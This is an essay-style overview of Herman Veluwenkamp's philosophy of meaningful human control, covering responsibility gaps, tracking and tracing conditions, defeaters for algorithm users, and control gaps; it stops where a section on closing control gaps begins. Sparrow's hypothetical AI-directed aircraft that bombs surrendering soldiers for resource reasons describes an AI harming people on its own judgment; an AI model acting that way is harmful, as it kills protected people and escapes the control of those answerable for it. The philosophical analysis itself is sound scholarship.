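# Herman Veluwenkamp on meaningful human control and responsibility for AI

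## Herman Veluwenkamp and the problem of responsibility for autonomous systems

Herman Veluwenkamp is a philosopher at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands who works on moral responsibility for autonomous systems, which are machines and software that operate with little or no human intervention. Common examples are self-driving cars and weapons that select their own targets. When such a system harms someone, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. Veluwenkamp studies this problem, as well as what control people need over these systems and how engineers can provide it.

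Veluwenkamp wrote software for large telecommunications companies for years before turning to philosophy. He told Vos (2025), in *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*, that ethical worries came up there only in chats at the coffee machine. He left to study philosophy at Groningen, where he took his PhD in 2020. His early work belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be objectively true. In *Inferentialist Truth Pluralism* (2021), he argued that philosophers who explain the meaning of moral words by their role in reasoning can also hold that there is more than one kind of truth. By then he had joined the ethics and philosophy of technology group at Delft University of Technology, where he began to publish on the control of artificial systems.

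He returned to Groningen in about 2023, and the Humane AI Group's page *dr. Herman Veluwenkamp* gives his post as Assistant Professor in Normative Ethics and the Digital Society. The University of Groningen's staff page *dr. H.M. Veluwenkamp* lists him as a member of the city of Groningen's ethics committee for data and technology, and of a Dutch committee drafting measures for the responsible use of risk-profiling algorithms, which score people or cases for further checks. He also belongs to the Centre for Meaningful Human Control in Delft. He told Vos that in his work on the municipal committee he sees officials choose software mostly on technical grounds, although political choices are involved too. One of his projects rates public systems from one to five stars for democratic control, using smart traffic lights as the test case. Somebody has to decide whether cyclists go first in a downpour,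 and at present a citizen can hardly find out how the lights assign priority or object to it.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when harm by an artificial agent seems to call for blame but nobody is a proper target for it. The classic statement is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for what machines do. A person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying how the machine will behave in normal operation. Someone who burns down his house with a normally working candle is therefore to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects candles to explode.

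Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores video images of the ground it crosses, with estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to steer. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover's decision depended on data it gathered on Mars. A similar problem arises when a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting while an important meeting goes ahead. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while in use, so the designer cannot even aim to remove every mistake, because the system needs mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough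 control to take responsibility. He thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

How much this proves depends on what someone is being blamed for. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warning, but he sets this aside as a separate issue, which it is not obviously. If someone controls the decision to release an unpredictable machine, they may bear some blame for that decision, and the responsibility gap then covers only the particular mishap.

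The problem is more serious in war, as Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the condition that a war is fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths it causes, and he gives two reasons for it. First, killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their families have a right to know who killed them and why. Second, courts cannot prosecute war crimes unless they can identify the culprits, and without prosecutions armies would predictably behave worse. Sparrow accepts that any war involves accidents for which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this the typical case.

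He then describes an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human who acted on those reasons would face trial, but it is unclear who should stand trial in this case.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and then those who deploy it assume the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks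 this comparison holds for the autonomous weapons of his day but fails for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would be held responsible for decisions he did not control. The last candidate is the machine itself, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it. Sparrow thinks this is possible only if the machine can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's soldiers. Since none of the three can fairly be held responsible, he concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical.

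The argument requires that a machine can have enough autonomy to relieve the officer of blame but too little to bear blame itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this is possible. They make their own decisions, their commanders do not fully control them, and they are too young to be punished appropriately. The analogy supports that point well, but it also invites the reply that most people would blame the commander who armed the children, even if he could not foresee each killing. Sparrow answers that holding the officer wholly responsible risks a grave injustice to him. That is persuasive if the officer had no way of knowing what he was sending out, but much less so if he knew that nobody could predict what the machine would do.

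Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that even if responsibility gaps do not exist, as several philosophers hold, we would still need to make sure that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires. Whether the gaps exist therefore matters less for the design of machines than one might expect.

### Why a human in the loop may lack control

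The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted to ask for more than human presence. Veluwenkamp defines a system as being under an agent's meaningful human control in a given context if the agent has the kind of control over it in that context that makes her morally responsible. A person "in the loop", who decides on the machine's recommendations or can always stop it, often lacks this kind of control, so keeping a human there is an obvious remedy for the problem of responsibility but does not always solve it.

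One of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images of biopsies, shows why. It is meant for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. Suppose that a nurse at such a clinic has to approve each result. She can press "accept" or "reject", so in a causal sense the outcome depends on her. But she cannot read the slides, and the program gives her no grounds for judging its results, so she does not know when to overrule it. Veluwenkamp holds that she would need this knowledge before anyone could appropriately hold her responsible for intervening or failing to. Matthias remarks that replacing her with a pathologist would solve the problem but remove the reason for having the machine. He adds that supervision also fails where a machine is too fast or handles too many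 variables for a person to follow, as when it controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

The same pressure applies to military systems. Sparrow grants that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he expects the speed of air combat to force humans out of the decision. He also notes that an enemy can easily attack the radio link to a human overseer. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer that has already sorted the blips on the screen into friend and foe.

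In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that, in general, a person can be present and able to influence part of a process while the parts that matter most morally remain beyond her reach. She may also lack the information or psychological capacity to respond well when she needs to. They therefore set out to explain what control consists of in terms an engineer could use, and Veluwenkamp builds on their account.

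### The 2018 account: tracking and tracing

The account adapts a theory of individual responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. On their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process in the agent that leads to the action must be moderately reason-responsive, which means that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and adjust the action to them. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the agent's own. She has to see, on the basis of suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and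 that others may praise or blame her for this. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion rule out ownership even if the resulting behaviour is perfectly flexible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random, and she cannot blame the coin afterwards. The example raises some doubt about Matthias's argument, since it suggests that failing to predict an outcome does not by itself excuse someone who knowingly chose an unpredictable way of reaching it.

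Their main idea is to treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process within one person's mind. If the process can also include software, sensors and several people, the same two requirements apply to the whole system, and its design must meet both.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For the requirement about facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the truth. A self-driving car that shares a road with cyclists, for example, would have to register a cyclist if one were ahead and register none if there were none, in rain or low sun as well as on the test track. A good record is not enough to meet this requirement.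 One image classifier was very successful at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but it turned out to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. In a 2016 crash, a car in autonomous mode misclassified a large white truck as sky, and the driver died.

The reasons the car has to respond to need not be the driver's, and can be those of legislators or designers. The car should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not its driver's own interpretation of them. So a car that won't tailgate for a driver in a hurry may still satisfy the condition. Engineers can make the condition easier to meet by changing the road. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under human control if it had its own lane.

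The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the car be able to fill a controlling role and be aware of having it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this person must understand, or at least be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is incapable at the moment of the crash and responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With the car, responsibility may trace back further, and to someone other than the driver.

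The behavior of an automated car may also trace back to nobody. Its engineers might know that it handles cyclists badly but assume that the driver will watch the road. The driver might accept that responsibility but believe, after a month of smooth trips, that the car sees everything. Then no single person both understands the car's limits and feels responsible for watching the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this pattern for programmers and military commanders, and they conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. For cars, they recommend finding out what drivers can manage when the system asks them to take over, and changing training and licensing accordingly. New liability rules alone would not teach drivers what the car can't do.

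These conditions are necessary, but they do not settle how reliable the car's responses must be or whose reasons are relevant. They also do not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. This is awkward for a condition stated in terms of moral reasons, and it suggests that the word "reasons" has two meanings here.

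In his first line of work, Veluwenkamp starts from this ambiguity and argues that a system should respond to the facts that count for or against an action, whatever the people behind the system intend. His second, developed with his Groningen colleague Frank Hindriks in *Artificial agents* (2024), moves the focus from missing blame to control gaps, which occur when the control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. His third belongs to conceptual engineering, which Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues define in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. This work concerns how engineers should choose among rival meanings of a word such as "control" or "freedom" before they build anything to serve it.

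## Which reasons a system under human control should follow

Researchers who applied the tracking condition to real machines took "reasons" to mean states of mind, such as intentions. In his 2022 paper, Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, and that correcting it creates a problem for anyone who uses the condition to determine who is responsible.

### Motivating and normative reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. A grandmother's illness is a reason to visit her even if nobody has told the family. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that someone acts on. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. People can also know the facts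 but misjudge what those facts give them reason to do. A device that packed Alida's bag according to her intentions would reproduce either kind of mistake.

Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, placed the reasons and people behind an automated car's behaviour on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. When a car steers right, the proximal reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway, and the more distal ones her plan to get home and her goal of doing well at work. Veluwenkamp objects that intentions, plans and goals are not, strictly speaking, reasons. They can conflict with each other and with the reasons a person has, so an engineer needs to know which of them the car should follow. He finds the same loose usage in work by Calvert and colleagues on truck platoons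 and by Steven Umbrello on smart homes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which came after his criticism, still describes tracking as a system's recognising and executing "human moral intentions".

Motivating and normative reasons both occur at every distance, from proximal to distal. The driver may be wrong about a proximal reason, that this exit leads home, or about a distal one, that an early night will help her at work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also treat the two distinctions as independent in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

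### The drug addict and the commander

Philosophers developed theories of reason-responsiveness to distinguish people who control their actions from people who do not, such as those who are hypnotized or addicted. A drug addict has normative reasons to stop, because she would have a better life and more friends, but she cannot act on them. She acts instead on a motivating reason, her craving together with her belief that the drug will satisfy it. If control meant responding to motivating reasons, she would have a lot of control. Veluwenkamp concludes that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's must be about normative reasons. Since meaningful human control owes part of its appeal to those theories, a system under such control must track normative reasons too. A smart thermostat should follow the reasons its owner has rather than her reasoning, which may be poor.

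The claim is convincing for the addict but less so for a machine. People ordinarily think they control a tool if it does what they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commander seems responsible for her unlawful attack because the weapon does what she wants. If the tracking condition required the weapon to respond to the facts that count against the attack, the weapon would fail it, and she would seem to lose the control that makes her responsible.

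Fischer and Ravizza's theory avoids this problem because it requires only that the process leading to an action could respond to good reasons, not that it always does. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and called it off, so the process that includes her and the weapon can still meet the condition. But this answer depends on her abilities and gives an engineer little guidance about the weapon.

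Reason internalists raise a different objection. They hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. If they are right, the two kinds of reason are not as separate as the argument needs. Veluwenkamp replies that on this view a villain has no reason to reform unless he wants to be good, which many people find hard to accept. Some internalists avoid this result by appealing to the motivations that everyone would share under ideal conditions. In that case, a system should track those ideal motivations, and tracking what people actually intend would still be a mistake. Other internalists accept the result about the villain. He concedes to them that his argument rests on an assumption about reasons, though it at least makes that assumption explicit.

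### The incompatibility argument

The second half of the paper concerns Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-relative reason cannot be fully stated without referring to the person who has it. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, his reason is agent-relative. If he should visit her because of the happiness it would produce, his reason is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians, who hold that people should maximise happiness, think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

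Veluwenkamp argues that they cannot accept meaningful human control as its defenders first presented it:

- **P1:** An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- **P2:** The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning this responsibility.
- **P3:** If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
- **Conclusion:** Meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

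To support P1, he distinguishes whether the right person is responsible from whether we know who that person is. Someone may be responsible even if nobody can identify her, perhaps because many people built the system or because its algorithm is opaque. He thinks an answer to Sparrow's worry about weapons has to deal with both problems. Suppose a weapon counted as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. This is a worthy aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the definition would not help anyone find the person responsible.

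In support of P2, Veluwenkamp cites defenders of the framework such as Calvert and colleagues, who hold that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to an outcome she did not directly cause.

P3 is the most important premise. Imagine that utilitarianism is true and a self-driving car has a designer and an operator. To apply the tracking condition, we would list each person's reasons and see whose the car follows. But the suffering that a crash would cause is as much a reason for the designer as for the operator, so the two lists are the same and the car can't follow one person's reasons without following the other's. Motivating reasons don't create this problem, because each belongs to a particular person's mind.

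The conclusion follows from P2 and P3 without P1. P1 mainly explains why someone would want P2 to be true, so a defender of the framework can give up P2 and still hold that meaningful human control should identify who is responsible.

One possible reply to P3 is that a shared reason can require different acts from different people. Veluwenkamp does not discuss this reply. The suffering a crash would cause is a reason for the designer to test the brakes on wet roads and for the operator to take the wheel when it rains. If the designer tested the brakes but the operator did not take the wheel, a utilitarian can blame the operator and not the designer.

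This shows that agent-neutral reasons do not make everyone equally responsible, but it does little to restore tracking's role in determining who is responsible. If the car fails to slow down on a wet road, it has failed to respond to a relevant fact, but someone still has to work out who should have dealt with the problem. That depends on what the designer and the operator each knew and could do, which falls under the tracing condition. The kind of fact the car missed may still provide a clue, since a camera that fails in low sun is more likely to be the designer's fault and a dirty lens the operator's. P3 is therefore too strong if it means that tracking can't help at all, but it is plausible if it means that tracking can't settle who is responsible.

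### What tracking does if tracing settles responsibility

Veluwenkamp sees three options. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then a standard for engineers would require rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which fit any moral theory, but then they could no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility and would have to justify the tracking condition another way. He prefers the third option, which is to give up P2. The tracking condition then requires only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone determines who is responsible.

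Tracking then becomes mainly a standard for how the system should behave. This explains why we would want it, but it fits awkwardly with his definition of meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible. Suppose an engineer releases a car knowing that it doesn't respond to cyclists. The car fails the tracking condition, yet the engineer is plainly responsible for the resulting crashes. If tracing is enough to make her responsible, it is unclear why the definition should include tracking. It might be better to use tracking to judge whether a system is fit for use, and tracing to determine who must answer for it.

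Baum and colleagues make a similar division for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In their example, the head of a research group uses an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve every reply without losing the benefit of the agent, so she sets rules and values in advance and specifies when it must consult her. These instructions are meant to make the agent track her more distal reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. But she is answerable for what the agent does because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if she was not at fault.

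### When reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that a system should track only normative reasons. A car should refuse if its owner tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. One could answer on Veluwenkamp's behalf that an adult's right to decide where to go is a normative reason for the car to obey. The disagreement would then be about how much weight this right has, which the distinction between normative and motivating reasons does not settle.

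Kozlovski's main objection is that normative reasons often fail to determine a choice. He uses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and often it would not. A system that tracks normative reasons perfectly would still need some way to choose in such cases.

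The scale from proximal to distal reasons does not solve this problem. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio suggest that a car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. For instance, it may let a driver take manual control but take it back if she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because her safety is the more distal reason. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a numerical value on this scale assumes a common unit that may not exist. He imagines an officer who must weigh deterrence against reconciliation when responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate the best answer. His objection applies less clearly to a ranking, which needs no unit, but someone still has to decide that safety comes first. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated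 Vehicles*, still holds that designers need ways to quantify the reasons underlying people's actions.

Undetermined choices also make tracing harder. If a system recommends giving an organ to one of two patients when the reasons favour neither, the doctor may be able to check that it did not rely on a clearly bad reason. But to justify the choice, she needs to know why it recommended this patient. Citing the patient's age isn't enough, since other factors favour the other patient. She may also hesitate to challenge a recommendation that looks reasonable, and then the decision no longer expresses her own values.

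"Follow the normative reasons" is therefore an incomplete instruction, though this doesn't show that systems should track motivating reasons instead. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but mentions Ruth Chang's view that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. If she is right, a system would have to allow for a person's own commitment when the other reasons don't settle the choice.

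### Designing for control and doubt

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make tracking and tracing more useful to engineers. The thirteen authors, who include Veluwenkamp, propose four properties that a system should have:

- **Moral limits:** Designers should specify the situations in which the system ought to operate as well as those in which it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not what people ought to use it for.
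- **Compatible representations:** People and machines need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.
- **Ability and authority:** Nobody should bear more responsibility than her ability and authority allow. A manager who merely signs off on an algorithm's hiring recommendations has the authority to reject them but may not be able to tell when she should.
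- **Links to human decisions:** People should know that they are responsible when they make a morally significant decision about the system, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to such decisions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider these properties necessary but not sufficient, and they do not say how much of each is enough. They illustrate the properties with an automated car and a hiring system but do not test them on a working system. One method they suggest for the second property, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's aims from their behaviour, but they warn that it assumes people plan more rationally than they do. If Veluwenkamp is right, the method may have another problem, because even a perfect inference would show what people want and not what they have reason to do.

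Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) address the manager's problem in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*. They call a user epistemically dependent on a system if she has difficulty verifying its output independently. Understanding the algorithm does not always help. A user can completely understand a program that answers by tossing a coin and still not know whether its answer is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore propose that designers provide defeaters, which are grounds for doubting an output.

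A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case. Both could have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes, who mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and killed 290 people. The commercial flight log was a rebutting defeater, and a warning that the operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system would have been an undercutting one. The crew had the log, but the ship's sharp turns sent the documents flying through the command centre, so a defeater also has to reach the user in a usable form.

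Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take a formal version of this distinction from the philosopher Kotzen. The support that evidence E gives to a hypothesis H is the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E | not H), and an undercutting defeater reduces this support. Suppose a program flags 80% of fraudulent benefit applications and 10% of honest ones, which gives a ratio of 8. If an official learns that the program flags 40% of honest applications from people with dual nationality, the ratio for that group falls to 2. If one application in a hundred is fraudulent, the chance that a flagged application from the group is fraudulent falls from about 7.5% to about 2%. A rebutting defeater lowers the probability of H both by itself and in combination with E.

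Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax agency used an algorithm that wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters, and the affair contributed to the cabinet's resignation in 2021. An official made the final decision at the first stage, but management had deliberately let her see only whether the system had flagged an application as suspicious. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest showing officials which features most influenced the result and whether it would change if the applicant had a different nationality. Applicants could also supply evidence that the system lacked, such as confirmation from the childcare provider.

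They admit that defeaters take time to assess and that too many could lead to worse decisions. An official who learns only that the system is unreliable still does not know whether the application is honest. The case also suggests that design is not enough if the institution is unwilling, since the agency kept requesting data on dual nationality even after the Dutch data protection authority had found the use of that data unlawful.

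In 2025 Veluwenkamp and Buijsman developed the idea into a proposal for operator contestability, which says that the people who oversee a system should receive defeaters so that they can challenge its output. Other philosophers use "contestability" for something the person affected by a decision can do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), for example, treats it as an ability to alter a past decision. Work on that kind of contestability is still relevant to operators. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), explanations of an algorithm's output support only the two weakest of four levels of challenge, while other kinds of evidence can support stronger ones. This suggests that documents from the childcare provider would help an operator challenge the output more than a list of influential features would.

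Defeaters are most useful where an output can be plainly wrong, as when the system labels an honest application fraudulent. They help less in Kozlovski's organ transplant case. A doctor might learn that the system had relied on faulty data, but if the reasons leave the choice open, no further fact will show her that the system chose the wrong patient.

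## From missing responsibility to insufficient control

Warnings about a system's output don't help when the system acts before anyone can read them, as many autonomous machines do. Matthias and Sparrow thought that nobody could be blamed for the harm these machines cause. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reject that conclusion and argue that the harms are either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real problem is that some machines pose too much risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks restated the argument in 2024 and extended it to organisations.

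### Why they deny that responsibility gaps exist

The procedure a company uses to combine its members' views can produce a decision that none of them directly supports. For this reason, philosophers such as Philip Pettit treat companies, universities and states as agents in their own right. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare these collective agents with autonomous machines. Both have enablers, who design, build, maintain or regulate them. An organisation also has operators, such as teachers or police officers, who contribute directly to what it does, whereas a fully autonomous machine has none.

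The comparison between organisations and machines also depends on what kind of agent each is. A minimal agent has beliefs, desires or intentions and can decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, an ability that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call moral control. They assume for most of the paper that organisations are moral agents and machines are only minimal ones. This explains why philosophers have reacted differently to responsibility gaps in the two cases. If a company is a moral agent, we can blame it and the gap closes. We cannot blame a machine, so Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons.

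Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that both reactions rest on a confused concept. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They then argue that there can be no such case:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
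3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Step 4, the key premise, applies the more general principle that someone has a reason to do something only if she can do it. The principle is plausible in extreme cases, since nobody has a reason to undo yesterday's crash, however much good that would do. It is less plausible for a woman who has gambled away the money she owes a friend. She can't repay him, yet it sounds odd to say that she has no reason to. A defender of the principle can answer that she has reasons to do other things, such as apologise and start saving. Similarly, after an accident that was nobody's fault, a company may have a reason to compensate the family without anyone having a reason to blame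 it.

The word "possible" is also somewhat ambiguous. People can easily blame an innocent engineer, so step 2 must mean that nobody can do so appropriately. Step 4 then means that a reason to blame requires an appropriate target. This is hard to deny, because blame is appropriate only if there is somebody it is appropriate to blame. But on this reading the argument mainly rules out one way of describing the problem.

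The argument also needs a small repair. Under step 5, anyone can be to blame, but step 2 excludes only human beings. If a company is to blame and all its members have good excuses, then steps 1 and 2 are both true. The contradiction follows only if step 2 also excludes artificial agents.

Other definitions avoid the contradiction. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, understands a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute and robust intuitions about how much there should be. Such a mismatch can exist even if the intuitions are wrong. Sparrow doesn't need the contradictory definition either. He can say that a killing is unjust because nobody is answerable for it, without claiming that blame is fitting. To answer him, one has to show that somebody is answerable or that nobody needs to be.

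### Blameless harm and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks try to show this by explaining why people think they see gaps. One explanation is that people conclude too quickly from a bad outcome that someone deserves blame. To be blameworthy, someone must be a moral agent, must have caused the outcome and must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong. Even then she may have a justification, as when she breaks a promise to help a friend move because her mother needs urgent care. Or she may have an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that is not her fault. A young child is exempt because he does not yet have enough moral control.

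Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think David Copp overlooked exemptions in his argument about organisations. Copp imagined a case in which every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification. He found it implausible that nobody was to blame, and concluded that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. They reply that an organisation might respond only to prudential reasons. It would then be exempt, and even a strong intuition that someone is to blame would not make it a moral agent.

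The other explanation is that people overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for a crash because of a decision he made while sober. People can also be indirectly to blame for harm that someone else causes. If you sabotage a stranger's car, you may be to blame for her accident.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to an industrial facility where the safety officers and managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. A machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people operating that part of the facility contributed to the accident, but they have an excuse because checking those measures was not their job. The safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame, unless they have an excuse of their own. If the artificial agent is a self-driving car, there are no operators, and the fault may lie with negligent engineers, who are easy to overlook because they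 are usually nowhere near the crash.

Pettit worries that people could exploit responsibility gaps by setting up an organisation to do their wrongs for them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who does this deliberately is to blame for setting up the organisation. This answer is convincing for deliberate schemes, but it is harder to apply to a company that avoids finding out what its product does, though one can often argue that the company should have known.

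A harder problem is how much blame there is. Suppose an engineer skips one test and the car later kills four people. Her fault seems small compared with that of a driver who killed four people on purpose. Christian List makes the related point that nothing guarantees the humans involved will bear as much responsibility as a person would for doing the same thing herself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call measuring blame by this comparison the anthropomorphic mistake. They think Sparrow makes it too, when he remarks that a human who did what the weapon did would face a war crimes charge. If a machine lacks moral agency, a young child is a better comparison, and we don't think any blame is missing when we don't blame a young child.

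The comparison with children weakens the case for responsibility gaps but does not settle it, because self-driving cars, unlike children, are manufactured and put on the road for profit. Gong (2025) gives this difference more weight. He treats responsibility gaps as real and would close them by assigning responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily exercised the earlier control that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. Neither condition requires fault. If a carefully built car kills someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, Gong's proposal could still make its manufacturer responsible, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the death an accident.

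In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also denies that the problem is a gap, but he thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility. If so, the difficulty after a crash may be dividing responsibility among many people.

### Control gaps and unacceptable risk

A machine may be dangerous even if no responsibility is missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. They include imitation to cover minimal agents, such as cars. A car can't care about cyclists, but engineers can build it to behave as if it did.

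Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one to explain how much control an agent should have. The drunk driver's judgement and reactions are impaired, so he exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The sober driver also has an accident, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, but she was neither negligent nor reckless. Since she is not to blame, they infer that the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the result. They conclude that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. The acceptable level of risk can be lower for machines than for people. We might forgive a human driver for being slow to react, since everyone sometimes is, but a car does not have to share that weakness.

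This approach lets people look for control gaps before anyone is hurt. The drunk driver had one even if he got home safely, and a car can have one for years without an accident. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not say how to decide which risks are acceptable, and much of the disagreement about self-driving cars or weapons will be about that.

They argue that control gaps give rise to a duty of moral control, a duty to make sure that an agent has enough moral control or imitates it well enough. Moral agents have this duty with respect to their own control. A driver, for example, should stay fit to drive. For artificial agents, the duty also falls on enablers. Designers and manufacturers are responsible for how a machine works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. Local governments also play a part because they shape the roads.

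Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this a second-order obligation because it requires someone to make sure that an agent can fulfil its other obligations. This description fits a driver or a company better than a machine. If a car is not a moral agent, it presumably has no obligations of its own, so the duty must rest on what its makers owe to the people it could hurt.

An enabler who neglects the duty is directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for any resulting harm. In an organisation, the same gap may excuse the operators. Bad management can leave employees short of supplies or under so much pressure that they make mistakes they could not reasonably have avoided. If the managers are to blame and the employees are not, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take this as a sign, though not proof, that the organisation has a control gap.

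Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers. A self-driving car's sensor might start to miss pedestrians after five years, in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The risk would then be unacceptable, but the engineers would have an excuse. If the car killed someone before anybody discovered the defect, there would be a control gap and nobody to blame. They can still deny that there is a responsibility gap, because they can deny that blame is fitting. But they can't then treat every control gap as evidence that someone neglected a duty.

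### Four ways to close a control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways to increase an agent's control and two ways to reduce the amount it needs.

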